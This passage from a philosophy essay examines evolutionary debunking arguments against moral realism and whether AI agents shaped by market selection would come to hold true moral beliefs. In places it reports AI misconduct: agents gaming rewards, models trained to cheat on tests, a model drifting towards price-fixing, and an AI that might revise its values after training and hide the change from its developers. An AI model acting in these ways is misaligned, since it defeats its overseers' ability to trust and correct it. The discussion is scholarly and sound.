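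David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since an agent could then believe that it ought to stop counting sand and feel no inclination to stop. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire could override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. Bostrom also allows that there may be objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and obey. The thesis could still hold, because an agent can be superb at planning and lack something else that full rationality requires. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers him irrational, but the man could plan his life flawlessly.

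Olle Häggström, whose argument Dung examines, thinks that metaethics might still support the optimist. If there are moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) would know them. If internalism is also true, so that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. Moral realism and internalism are both fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, against 45% for the opposite view.

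Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and have no inclination to follow their conclusions. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say she is not sincerely judging that she ought to do anything, whatever words she uses. An AI system might likewise tell us that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paper clips, and the internalist could add only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

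A superintelligence could presumably reconsider its deepest goals, as people sometimes do, but an agent that wants only paper clips has a reason not to change its goal, since the change would lead to fewer paper clips. Dung also observes that developers can train a system to be very good at raising almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. This suggests that a system can be competent without having good aims, though it does not settle what such systems want, because an agent's goal may differ from the reward that trained it. Dung leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle the whole range of real-world tasks regardless of which reward it was trained on. If it could not, Railton's suggestion would look more promising.

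### Reflection

Perhaps agents that reason well enough will find the moral truth regardless of what shaped them. Parfit thought that evolution had distorted humanity's earliest moral beliefs and that people were gradually overcoming the distortions.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses history to argue that we know some moral truths by reason, as we know mathematical ones. Over the centuries, societies have moved on many separate issues towards what he calls liberalism, a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, most have abolished torture, and women have gained the vote. Huemer argues that this happened too quickly for genetic change to explain it,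 and on too many issues to be a cultural accident. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have come to see this.

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. Early human bands overthrew their domineering leaders and enforced equality, at least among men. Farming brought hierarchy back. Most people in a hierarchy dislike being abused, and they resist out of self-interest when they can. As societies become richer and less violent, their members also find it easier to empathise with others, which makes them more liberal. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth. He claims only to have removed one argument for realism, not to have refuted it.

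A realist could answer that empathy makes us notice suffering, and suffering is bad. This is another third-factor reply, and it requires a bridge claim. It would also apply to AI agents only if they had something like empathy. If Cofnas is right, agents that do not fear abuse and feel nothing for others have no reason to drift towards liberal values. Huemer's account is more encouraging, but he thinks moral knowledge may take centuries to accumulate and perhaps only a small minority of our moral beliefs amount to knowledge. Even on his view, a clever agent could be wrong about many moral questions for a long time.

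McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, agrees with Street that reflection cannot free us from evolution's influence. He argues against William FitzPatrick, who says that we condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls because we grasp what makes it wrong, such as its cruelty and injustice. McKay asks how we came to think that cruelty counts against an action. If evolution gave us that starting point, any problem with it also affects the reflection that builds on it.

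McKay still trusts reflection in mathematics, since selection favoured ancestors who could count. The same contrast between mathematics and morality applies to AI agents. An agent selected for test scores loses marks for bad arithmetic, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could check their proof by computer. Nothing similar penalises an agent for a false belief about what it owes others, unless the test writers use their own moral judgement.

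Realists can look for moral beliefs that selection did not produce. Pellegrino's *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism. Not a Real Threat for Realists* (2017) proposes a principle of impartiality, which evolution does not easily explain. McKay thinks such beliefs face a different problem. We trust our eyesight partly because selection weeded out creatures that saw badly, but if no selection process shaped a moral belief, nothing has weeded out the false alternatives. Cofnas also offers a possible evolutionary explanation for universal benevolence.

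Another proposal would suit language models especially well, since they learn concepts from enormous amounts of text. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that some moral truths hold by virtue of the concepts in them, so that anyone who fully understands "cruelty" and "wrong" can see that cruelty is wrong. McKay replies that understanding the word "mermaid" is enough to know that mermaids have tails, but not that mermaids exist. Error theorists understand moral words as well as anyone and still think that nothing is wrong.

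The central disagreement is that Huemer thinks reason can recognise a moral truth without relying on intuitions that selection supplied, and McKay thinks it can't. If Huemer is right, better reasoners should be better at recognising moral truths, and AI agents may eventually recognise some that we miss. Neither Huemer nor McKay has a way to check moral beliefs by a standard the other would have to accept.

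### Inheritance from human writing

Language models learn to talk about right and wrong from people, so they may inherit whatever reliability our moral beliefs have. Suppose that natural selection led people to the true belief that pain is bad, and people wrote this down. A model that learns the belief from their writing also has a true belief, and the third-factor reply indirectly explains why. This argument requires no link between sales and value, so it is a better ground for optimism than the selection of AI agents, but it works only if the third-factor defence of human moral beliefs works.

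Models can inherit our errors in the same way. Huemer quotes Aristotle, who saw nothing wrong with hunting people to enslave them, and any large collection of human writing includes views like his. Dale and Saad point out that some people are sadists, and think humanity's moral record gives us reason to fear AI systems that share our preferences as well as those that don't. A model may also learn what people think is right without learning to care about it. An AI built by copying a human brain in detail would inherit much more of a person than a language model does. It might start with that person's motives, but Bostrom warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

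Inherited values might not last long under continued selection. Suppose that 99% of agents have learned a scruple against misleading customers, and that the 1% without it leave 5% more copies than the others in each generation. After about 94 generations, half of all agents would lack the scruple. With a 20% advantage, this would take about 25 generations. A human generation takes decades, but developers can replace an agent within months.

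Fresh training on human writing could slow or stop the decline. In the same example, the scruple survives almost everywhere if retraining restores it in at least 5% of the agents that lack it in each generation. With the 20% advantage, the required share is about 17%. The scruple is harder to restore if developers train new models mainly on the outputs of older ones, because a model that has lost it will pass on the loss. Selection can also damage a value without acting on it directly. Training some models to cheat on programming tests worsened their conduct in situations unrelated to programming.

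Agents might protect the values they inherit. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But he says an agent might adopt a new goal to become a more trustworthy partner, or discard part of its values if storing that part takes too many resources for how much it is ever likely to matter. An agent might therefore drop a scruple about a rare situation. Even if an agent keeps its values, that does not stop less scrupulous rivals from multiplying.

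### Choice by people

Developers can test agents for honesty and drop the ones that lie, buyers can refuse to pay for them, and regulators can ban them. Cofnas describes a similar process in human prehistory. In his account, which builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work, the majority in each band agreed on rules and punished people who broke them, which favoured people with a conscience. Unlike natural selection, this selection had a purpose. If the rule-makers had learned moral truths by reason, their rules could have shaped descendants whose intuitions matched those truths. Cofnas calls this realist social selection and thinks it probably did not happen.

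Developers could attempt something similar with AI agents. Selection would then track moral truth, but only because the people choosing already knew some of it. McKay similarly argues that the moral norms our ancestors passed on are reliable only if our ancestors got the moral facts right when they chose them. People's choices can therefore spread moral knowledge without adding to it.

Developers' existing moral knowledge may be enough for practical purposes. A developer who knows that cheating pensioners is wrong can remove agents that do it without having a theory of why it is wrong. It is harder to find out which agents would cheat when nobody is checking. The people choosing agents may also have other priorities. For example, an airline may want to keep a complaints agent that saves it money by withholding refunds.

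A realist might want developers to aim higher, so that agents can correct our mistakes. Dale and Saad discuss, among other aims, an AI that follows whatever the true moral theory recommends, even if nobody yet knows what that is. But it is much easier for developers to measure what people prefer than what is good, and Dale and Saad think many moral notions resist measurement. If evolution has made all our moral judgements unreliable, we should also doubt our judgement that AI ought to follow the true theory.

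Even an agent with true moral beliefs would not necessarily suit us. Dung observes that a morally good superintelligence might cause humanity's extinction if our extinction were morally good, and that we probably should not resist in that case. In a less extreme case, the agent might conclude that people must stop raising broiler chickens.

### If moral truth depends on attitudes

Street would reject the first step of the optimist's argument, because she thinks there is no independent moral truth for an AI agent to discover. On her view, an agent that cares only about growth can misunderstand what its own values imply, but no outside standard makes those values false.

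If an AI agent empties people's savings accounts, this is bad by their values, and they have reason to stop it even if it could never come to agree. On Street's view, we also lose the hope that reflection will lead everyone to the same values. Two agents that reason perfectly from different values may disagree more after reflection than they did before.

Inheritance and choice remain useful because both can make an agent's values resemble ours. In one respect, this can satisfy an anti-realist more than a realist, who must also ask whether our values are right. An anti-realist who judges by the values she holds after careful reflection has no further standard to worry about.

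Dale and Saad doubt that this removes the threat of debunking. The claim that morality depends on our attitudes does not seem to depend on our attitudes, so a debunker can ask whether evolution distorted our judgement about that claim too. Facts about evolution can also affect what a person's own values support. If someone believes it is always wrong to waste food, but would give that up after reflecting with full information, including the belief's evolutionary origin, then a simple form of constructivism implies that the belief is already false.

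### AI agents that meet debunking arguments

Even an agent with good values might lose them. Dale and Saad argue that a capable AI may encounter an evolutionary debunking argument and revise its values in response. Most people who read Street's debunking argument go on caring about their children, but an AI might conclude, even if the argument is unsound, that the belief that early death is bad came from evolution, has no connection with the truth, and no longer deserves any weight.

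Developers could try to keep such arguments from the AI, but Dale and Saad expect this to fail. The premises are scattered across a large body of text, and removing the relevant patterns of reasoning would probably damage other abilities. An AI might also notice the gap and infer that somebody hid the argument because it justified a change of values. If the AI first encounters the argument after training, its values may shift once testing is over, and it may have a reason to conceal the shift.

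Training the AI on debunking arguments has its own dangers. An AI that accepted all of them would soon lose the values its developers wanted, and one that learned to accept only the good ones might generalise badly. For example, if it learned to give up a bias towards humans because the bias came from tribal feeling, it might also dismiss the importance of friends and family for the same reason. It could also seek out arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy.

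An agent might also apply the argument to its developers, since evolution shaped them and people often influence others' values for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. An agent selected for sales would have particularly good evidence about its own selection, since it could read the sales figures that determined which of its predecessors people copied.

Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. A safe AI could become dangerous by responding wrongly to a debunking argument, while the right response would not make a dangerous AI safe. People should also be able to correct the AI later. Dale and Saad also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An argument that corrupted one member would then be less likely to corrupt the decision.

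They propose testing a parliament of three copies of the language model GPT-4, which developers would train to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. They would show the copies fabricated evidence that evolution gave people the belief that early death is bad, without any link to moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

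A parliament made up of copies of one model may not work, since an argument that persuades one copy could persuade them all. Dale and Saad allow for members with different designs and training data. They also admit that the approach suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. A parliament that required all its members to agree might rarely act. Customers would probably prefer a single agent that gets the work done, so selection for market share could remove the safeguard.

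## Whether the failure of the coincidence for AI undermines the defence of human moral knowledge

Selection among AI agents favours good things only under special conditions. This may be a problem for third-factor defences of human moral knowledge, which appeal to what selection favoured in humans. If another selection process could leave clever agents confident in false moral beliefs, we need a reason to think that ours did better.

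### An agent that copies Enoch's defence

Imagine a line of sales agents that has spread because agents that care about growth win more customers. The latest agent in the line reasons well and has read Enoch. It believes that the growth of its business is good and that human lives matter only as far as they contribute to growth. Debunkers could then argue as follows:

1. Selection for market share favoured growth and led these agents to believe that growth is good.
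2. If growth is good, then what explains this belief also makes it true, and selection has made the agents' moral beliefs roughly reliable.
3. This is Enoch's defence of our moral beliefs, with growth in place of survival.
4. The agent's moral beliefs conflict with ours, so they cannot all be true.
5. A defence that both sides can use cannot show which side is right.
6. So Enoch's defence gives us no reason to think that our beliefs are the true ones.

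Step 4 depends on what the agent believes. Enoch claims only that survival is at least somewhat good, so an agent that thought growth was also somewhat good would not contradict him. The conflict comes from the agent's further belief that human lives have no value apart from growth. Selection for market share need not produce that belief, though it might if caring about people reduced sales.

Probabilities help to show what follows from step 5. Suppose you think that our values are nine times as likely to be right as the agent's. You then learn E, the fact that someone can construct a third-factor defence of our values. By Bayes' rule, your new odds are

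old odds × Pr(E | we are right) / Pr(E | the agent is right).

People could construct the defence in either case, because evolution would have led us to value survival and anyone can add the premise that survival is good. The probability that they could construct it is therefore 1 in both cases, and the odds stay at nine to one. So Enoch's defence is not evidence for our values, and the agent's copy of it is not evidence against them. To reach scepticism, the debunker needs a further premise, for example that we know a moral claim only if we can show, without assuming it, that we are better placed to judge than someone who denies it.

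Not everyone can use the defence. A woman who thinks that only counting grains of sand is worthwhile cannot say that evolution made her a good judge of value. By her own standards evolution favoured worthless things, so if her belief is true, it is true by luck. But selection tends to make creatures value what it favours, so the creatures it shapes most thoroughly can most easily defend their values this way.

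### Luck in what selection favoured

The other argument concerns luck, and does not require any AI agent to hold moral beliefs:

1. If moral facts have no effects, selection did not favour survival in our ancestors because survival is good.
2. So it is lucky that selection favoured something good, unless selection could hardly have favoured anything else.
3. Selection among AI agents favours sales, compute or test scores, which are good only in some circumstances.
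4. So selection can favour something else, and the match between fitness and value is a local fact about the process that produced us.
5. So the realist's account of our moral knowledge still contains an unexplained piece of luck.

Enoch doubted that evolution could have aimed at anything but survival and reproduction. A realist can reply that this was a claim about natural selection, and that it remains true. Our ancestors had to live long enough to breed, whereas a developer can copy an agent that has run for only a few minutes. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and only possibilities close to our own history affect whether our beliefs are safe. Since we could not easily have been selected for sales, the realist can argue that the failure of the coincidence for AI does not make our moral beliefs unsafe.

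The comparison with a watch helps less than it seems to, because we can check a watch against other clocks. Some of the alternatives are also much closer to our own history than selection for sales is. Darwin imagined people raised like hive-bees, who would still have evolved by natural selection but would have thought it a duty to kill their brothers. We therefore don't need AI agents to show that the match is local, though they may become the first products of a different kind of selection that can state their values.

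Hull, in *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism*, argues that we should not make too much of this luck. If different causes would have changed a judgement, it could have been mistaken, but that is no reason to think it is. Hull also rejects Street's claim that there are countless ways to get morality wrong, since there are countless ways to get it right too. Hull thinks realists care only whether morality basically requires regard for other people, and that before any evidence the odds of this are even. This goes too far in the other direction, because sorting the possibilities into two groups does not make the groups equally likely. A lottery ticket must either win or lose, for example, but its chance of winning is far below one half.

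So this argument makes realism somewhat less plausible without showing that any moral belief is false. Enoch already conceded one coincidence, and AI agents make it harder for him to say that any process of selection would have produced it.

### Certifying a source by using it

Critics also accuse third-factor replies of bootstrapping, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Suppose a cook tests her kitchen scale by putting flour on it, reading 500 grams, concluding that the flour weighs 500 grams, and noting that the scale was right. After a hundred such trials, she concludes that the scale has never made an error. She has learned nothing about its accuracy, because a broken scale would have passed the same test. Enoch likewise uses our moral sense to establish that survival is good, and then uses the goodness of survival to show that our moral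 sense is reliable. The sales agent looks unreliable to us, but it passes this test too.

Koon (2021) makes a similar point in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* with a story about Alex, whose colleague has spiked his coffee with a drug that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home Alex sees three geese in a field and reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because the geese are right there. Koon thinks Alex breaks an independence requirement. Once we have good evidence that a source of belief is unreliable, we must set aside the beliefs it gives us when we decide whether to trust it. Without our moral intuitions, we would have no more reason to connect goodness with survival than with death and misery. By the same rule, the sales agent would have to set aside its belief in growth.

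Korman and Locke also reject third-factor replies, but not because they think the replies are circular. If we could never rely on a disputed belief, meeting one person who doubts everything would leave us with no justified beliefs. If we needed independent evidence for every source before we used it, we would need further evidence for the source of that evidence, and so on without end. We have to trust some sources by default, such as perception and memory, and debunkers have given no good reason to exclude our moral sense. Berker thinks that justifying our most basic faculties without relying on them is among the hardest problems in philosophy. He argues that evolution adds little to this old problem and that Street's own anti-realism does not solve it.

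Koon's requirement is less demanding than those rules. It applies only when the independent evidence, on balance, suggests that a source is unreliable, so we don't have to prove that the source is reliable. Our eyesight passes because selection favoured animals that saw accurately, but Koon thinks our moral sense fails because selection favoured it for making us cooperate. Even so, Koon calls the independence requirement the least secure part of the argument, since some respectable theories of evidence do without it.

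### Setting all our moral beliefs aside

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova answers the debunkers differently, with a dilemma. If we may rely on some moral claims when we assess the effects of evolution, we can start from a claim such as "pain is bad", see that evolution inclined us to believe it, and use beliefs like this to correct others. If we may not, we cannot say that evolution led us astray, because that would require knowing something about what is morally true. Vavova compares the debunker to an optometrist, who has to give some evidence that your colour vision is faulty, since the bare possibility is not enough.

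A debunker might reply that we can recognise a bad method without knowing anything about its subject. Suppose you try to identify the nineteenth American president by drawing a name from a hat that contains all 45. You can work out that you have about a 2% chance of being right even if you know nothing about presidents. Vavova answers that you do know something relevant, which is that the slip you draw has no connection with who held the office. The debunker needs a similar premise about evolution and morality, and defending it requires moral assumptions.

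Koon has a case designed to show that no such knowledge is needed. A physicist gives Pete a clicking box and says it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete later learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome and discarded it as defective. He should stop trusting it as a detector, although he has no idea what such fields are. Koon explains this by a general rule that things selected or designed for one job are rarely good at an arbitrary different one. But Pete presumably assumes that the fields have nothing to do with keeping time, and this looks like the kind of background assumption that Vavova says we need. Katzke also argues that debunkers can escape Vavova's dilemma.

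If Vavova's dilemma works, it works equally well for the sales agent. If the agent may assume that growth is good, it can say that selection favoured something good and use that belief to correct its others. If it may assume nothing about morality, then learning that its ancestors spread because they sold well gives it no evidence that it is mistaken. Vavova claims only that debunkers have given us no reason to think we are wrong, and says that showing we are right is a separate task. The dilemma can therefore block scepticism, but it gives us no reason to favour our moral beliefs over the agent's.

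Defenders of third-factor replies may accept this. Klenk (2018) points out in *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics* that they aim to explain how our moral beliefs could be reliable, not to justify moral norms. Similarly, an explanation of how the eye works helps to explain how you could know that there is a tree in your garden, but doesn't prove that there is one. On this reading, step 6 of the debunker's argument is true but doesn't undermine the defence, because our reasons for thinking that survival is good come from elsewhere, perhaps from reflecting on particular lives and deaths. But Enoch's reply wouldn't help someone who already doubted those reasons.

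### Beliefs that the facts do not explain

Korman and Locke think that realists are in trouble as soon as they concede that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor are explained by them. In one example, Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He believes that a proton caused it because some Martians with impressive minds told him that protons cause such streaks. He then discovers that the Martians had done no physics and simply liked the sound of the word "proton". Suppose a law of Martian psychology ensures they would always have said "proton", and a law of physics ensures that protons cause such streaks. Jack's belief could not easily have been false, but he ought to give it up once he knows how he came by it.

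A defender of third-factor replies will want to add that in the moral case one fact explains both the belief and its truth. Korman and Locke change the story to allow for this. Jack learns in the normal way that someone has just fired a proton through the chamber, and he concludes without looking that there is a streak. The firing explains both the streak and Jack's belief in it. He should still suspend judgement, because he inferred the streak from the firing by trusting the Martians. Enoch's reply relies on the bridge claim in the same way, to get from the fact that something promotes survival to the belief that it is good.

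The bridge claim may also be the belief that a third factor is least able to explain. Feeding a child is good because food keeps the child alive and survival is good. But if the goodness of survival is a basic moral truth, nothing explains it, so no single fact can explain both that truth and our belief in it. If survival is good only because of some other good, such as freedom from pain, the same problem arises for that other good. Robust realists already deny that the truth explains the belief, and in this case they would have no third factor to offer instead.

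Korman and Locke's general principle is that people should suspend their beliefs about a subject if they think that no facts about that subject explain those beliefs or are explained by them. This allows ordinary inferences. If you see a fire in the hearth and infer that smoke is coming out of the chimney, that smoke does not explain your belief, but smoke you saw on earlier occasions does. They admit that the principle faces difficulties over how to decide what a belief is about. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* argues that the principle has two readings, and that it is implausible on one and harmless to non-naturalists on the other. But even this response recommends an account other than Enoch's.

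If Korman and Locke are right, the third-factor defence of human moral knowledge fails with or without the sales agent. The agent would have to suspend its belief that growth is good on learning why it holds it, but robust realists would also have to suspend their belief that survival is good. This leaves the views on which moral facts help to explain our beliefs. Korman and Locke mention naturalism, the view that God gave us reliable moral faculties, and the view that reason perceives moral truths somewhat as our eyes perceive objects.

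### Disagreeing with a differently selected agent

The debunker can also appeal directly to disagreement. Koon imagines explorers who meet the Transarcturians, aliens very like us except that they feel a strong obligation to keep out of certain regions of their planet. The explorers work out that these regions once held radioactive thorium, which altered the genes of anyone who entered before having children, so selection favoured aliens who felt they must stay away. The thorium has since decayed into lead, but the sense of duty remains. Some of the aliens' philosophers think they should minimise the total time spent in these regions, while others think each alien has a duty to stay out, which other duties can outweigh. Koon thinks the aliens should stop trusting these beliefs once they hear the explanation, and that only "pure chauvinism" would lead us to treat our own moral beliefs differently.

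A realist could reply that avoiding cliffs and feeding children do people good all the time, whereas staying away did the aliens no good even when the thorium was there, since Koon stipulates that the radiation harmed nobody's children. But an alien philosopher could answer that staying out of forbidden places is simply good, and that selection therefore gave the aliens true beliefs. We would think this absurd, just as the sales agent might think it absurd to value a customer who will never buy anything.

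One side may be wrong. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (Klenk 2017) discusses a pill that ruins the thinking of 95% of the people who take it. Andrew Moon argued that someone may go on trusting himself after taking the pill if a reliable scientist told him beforehand that he was immune. Klenk imagines two people who take the pill. Anton is immune and remembers the scientist telling him so. Bert is not immune, but he has an equally vivid false memory of the same conversation. Neither can tell by introspection which of the two he is.

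Externalists hold that whether a person may keep a belief can depend on facts the person cannot detect, such as whether the pill worked, so they can say that Anton may trust himself and Bert may not. A realist could then say that we are in Anton's position and the sales agent is in Bert's. We would have moral knowledge even though we could not prove it to the agent, or to ourselves without relying on our moral beliefs. But Klenk argues that realists cannot use Moon's strategy even if externalism is true. Anton at least has evidence from before he took the pill, whereas we have no moral beliefs from before evolution shaped us.

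Folke Tersman thinks that disagreement limits which bridge claims a realist may use. According to Klenk, Tersman requires the beliefs a realist wants to defend to be varied and rich enough to support the bridge claim. They must also be free of radical disagreement, meaning disagreement that nobody can trace to a translation error, bad reasoning or a lack of imagination. If two people's evolved tastes lead them to opposite views about whether eating sweets is permissible, and neither has made a mistake of this kind, we should doubt the claim that sweet food is best. Tersman assumes that people ought to become less confident when they are in such a disagreement.

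The sales agent looks like the radical opponent Tersman has in mind. We can say it went wrong because its ancestors spread by selling, but it can say the same of us because ours spread by surviving. Neither explanation identifies a mistake in reasoning, and each depends on a moral premise the other side rejects.

Klenk replies that Tersman's limits do not constrain the realist. One of his reasons is that a set of beliefs that supports a bridge claim will still support it however many beliefs we add. This is doubtful, since learning that a witness was drunk weakens testimony that was convincing before. He also argues that some disagreements are irrelevant because they cannot be about the beliefs the realist wants to defend. Finally, he cites recent studies of human societies as evidence that people do not actually disagree about a rich and varied set of moral beliefs. Those studies cover only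 humans, so they are not evidence about a differently selected agent. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), Enoch is also fairly relaxed about disagreement. Some of the arguments he considers plainly fail, and he sees no reason to think realists can't meet the challenge that others pose.

### Whether an actual disagreement matters more

Philosophers had already imagined such an opponent without AI. Street describes an ideally coherent Caligula who delights in torturing children. According to Hull, the realist's real difficulty is to show why regard for others should bind someone like this, who sees no value in it. If imagining Caligula already threatens our moral knowledge, building a sales agent adds nothing to the threat. If it does not, it would be odd if a company could create a threat by training a model.

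The mere existence of an agent that disagrees with us is weak evidence that our moral beliefs are wrong. Someone could train a model to classify odd numbers as wicked, and that would give us no reason to believe they are. A disagreement should worry us if we have some reason to think the other party is a good judge of the question. Ten thousand copies of one agent add little more evidence than one, because their judgments are not independent.

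But an actual agent could provide evidence that an imagined one cannot. Philosophers stipulate that Caligula reasons perfectly. A realist can deny that this is possible and say that anyone who thought clearly enough about torture would see that it is wrong. It would be much harder to maintain that clear thinking leads to regard for others if an agent proved new theorems, understood human suffering in detail, reflected for a long time, and still valued human lives only for their contribution to growth. If agents that people had selected by very different criteria all came to value human lives after reflection, realists who trust reason could take some encouragement.

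Language models would be poor subjects for this test. They learn about morality from human writing, so they may agree with us only because of what they have read, and any disagreement may reflect a quirk of training. What a model says about right and wrong may also differ from whatever guides its behaviour. Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal and later moved towards it anyway, which looked more like failing to act on a standard than rejecting it. No experiment has yet shown an AI system that, after careful thought, sincerely believes growth matters more than human lives.

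An actual language model would share many of our moral beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong and that promises matter. If it came to value growth above everything else, we could argue with it from that common ground, because it could not hold that view without giving up some of its other beliefs. An agent whose only moral beliefs came from selection for sales would be harder to persuade, but nobody has built one.

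### Which versions of the reply suffer most

Enoch's version is the most vulnerable to this objection. An AI agent can make the same argument by changing one word, and part of Enoch's reply to the worry about luck was that evolution could not have selected for anything else. His bridge claim is modest, which gives him some protection, since an agent contradicts it only by denying that human survival is even somewhat good.

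Brosnan's reply is somewhat better protected. The agent cannot borrow his bridge claim, that whatever promotes well-being is good, because its success often does not promote well-being. It has to invent a rival claim, for example that whatever helps the firm is good. But Brosnan's reply depends on a match between what selection favoured and what promotes well-being, and sellers that cooperate to keep prices high show that this match is local too. He expected the match to be imperfect, so this damages his reply less than Enoch's.

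The argument about luck has little force against Skarsaune's reply, which works no matter which activities selection has made pleasant. A sentient agent that enjoys closing sales and a person who enjoys swimming can both rely on his claim that pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, and their conclusions are compatible. An agent that feels nothing could still reject this claim and say that only growth matters, and Skarsaune could not refute it without relying on his own moral judgement.

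Wielenberg's reply is about as secure, because it does not require anything favoured by selection to be good. The agent could deny that our mental faculties give us rights, but it would then have to give up the same argument for its own rights.

The charge of bootstrapping and Korman and Locke's objection apply to all four versions, because each needs a moral premise that moral facts did not lead us to believe. Skarsaune's and Wielenberg's versions are the most secure against the sales agent, but they do little to defend beliefs about what we owe to strangers, which are the beliefs the agent disputes.
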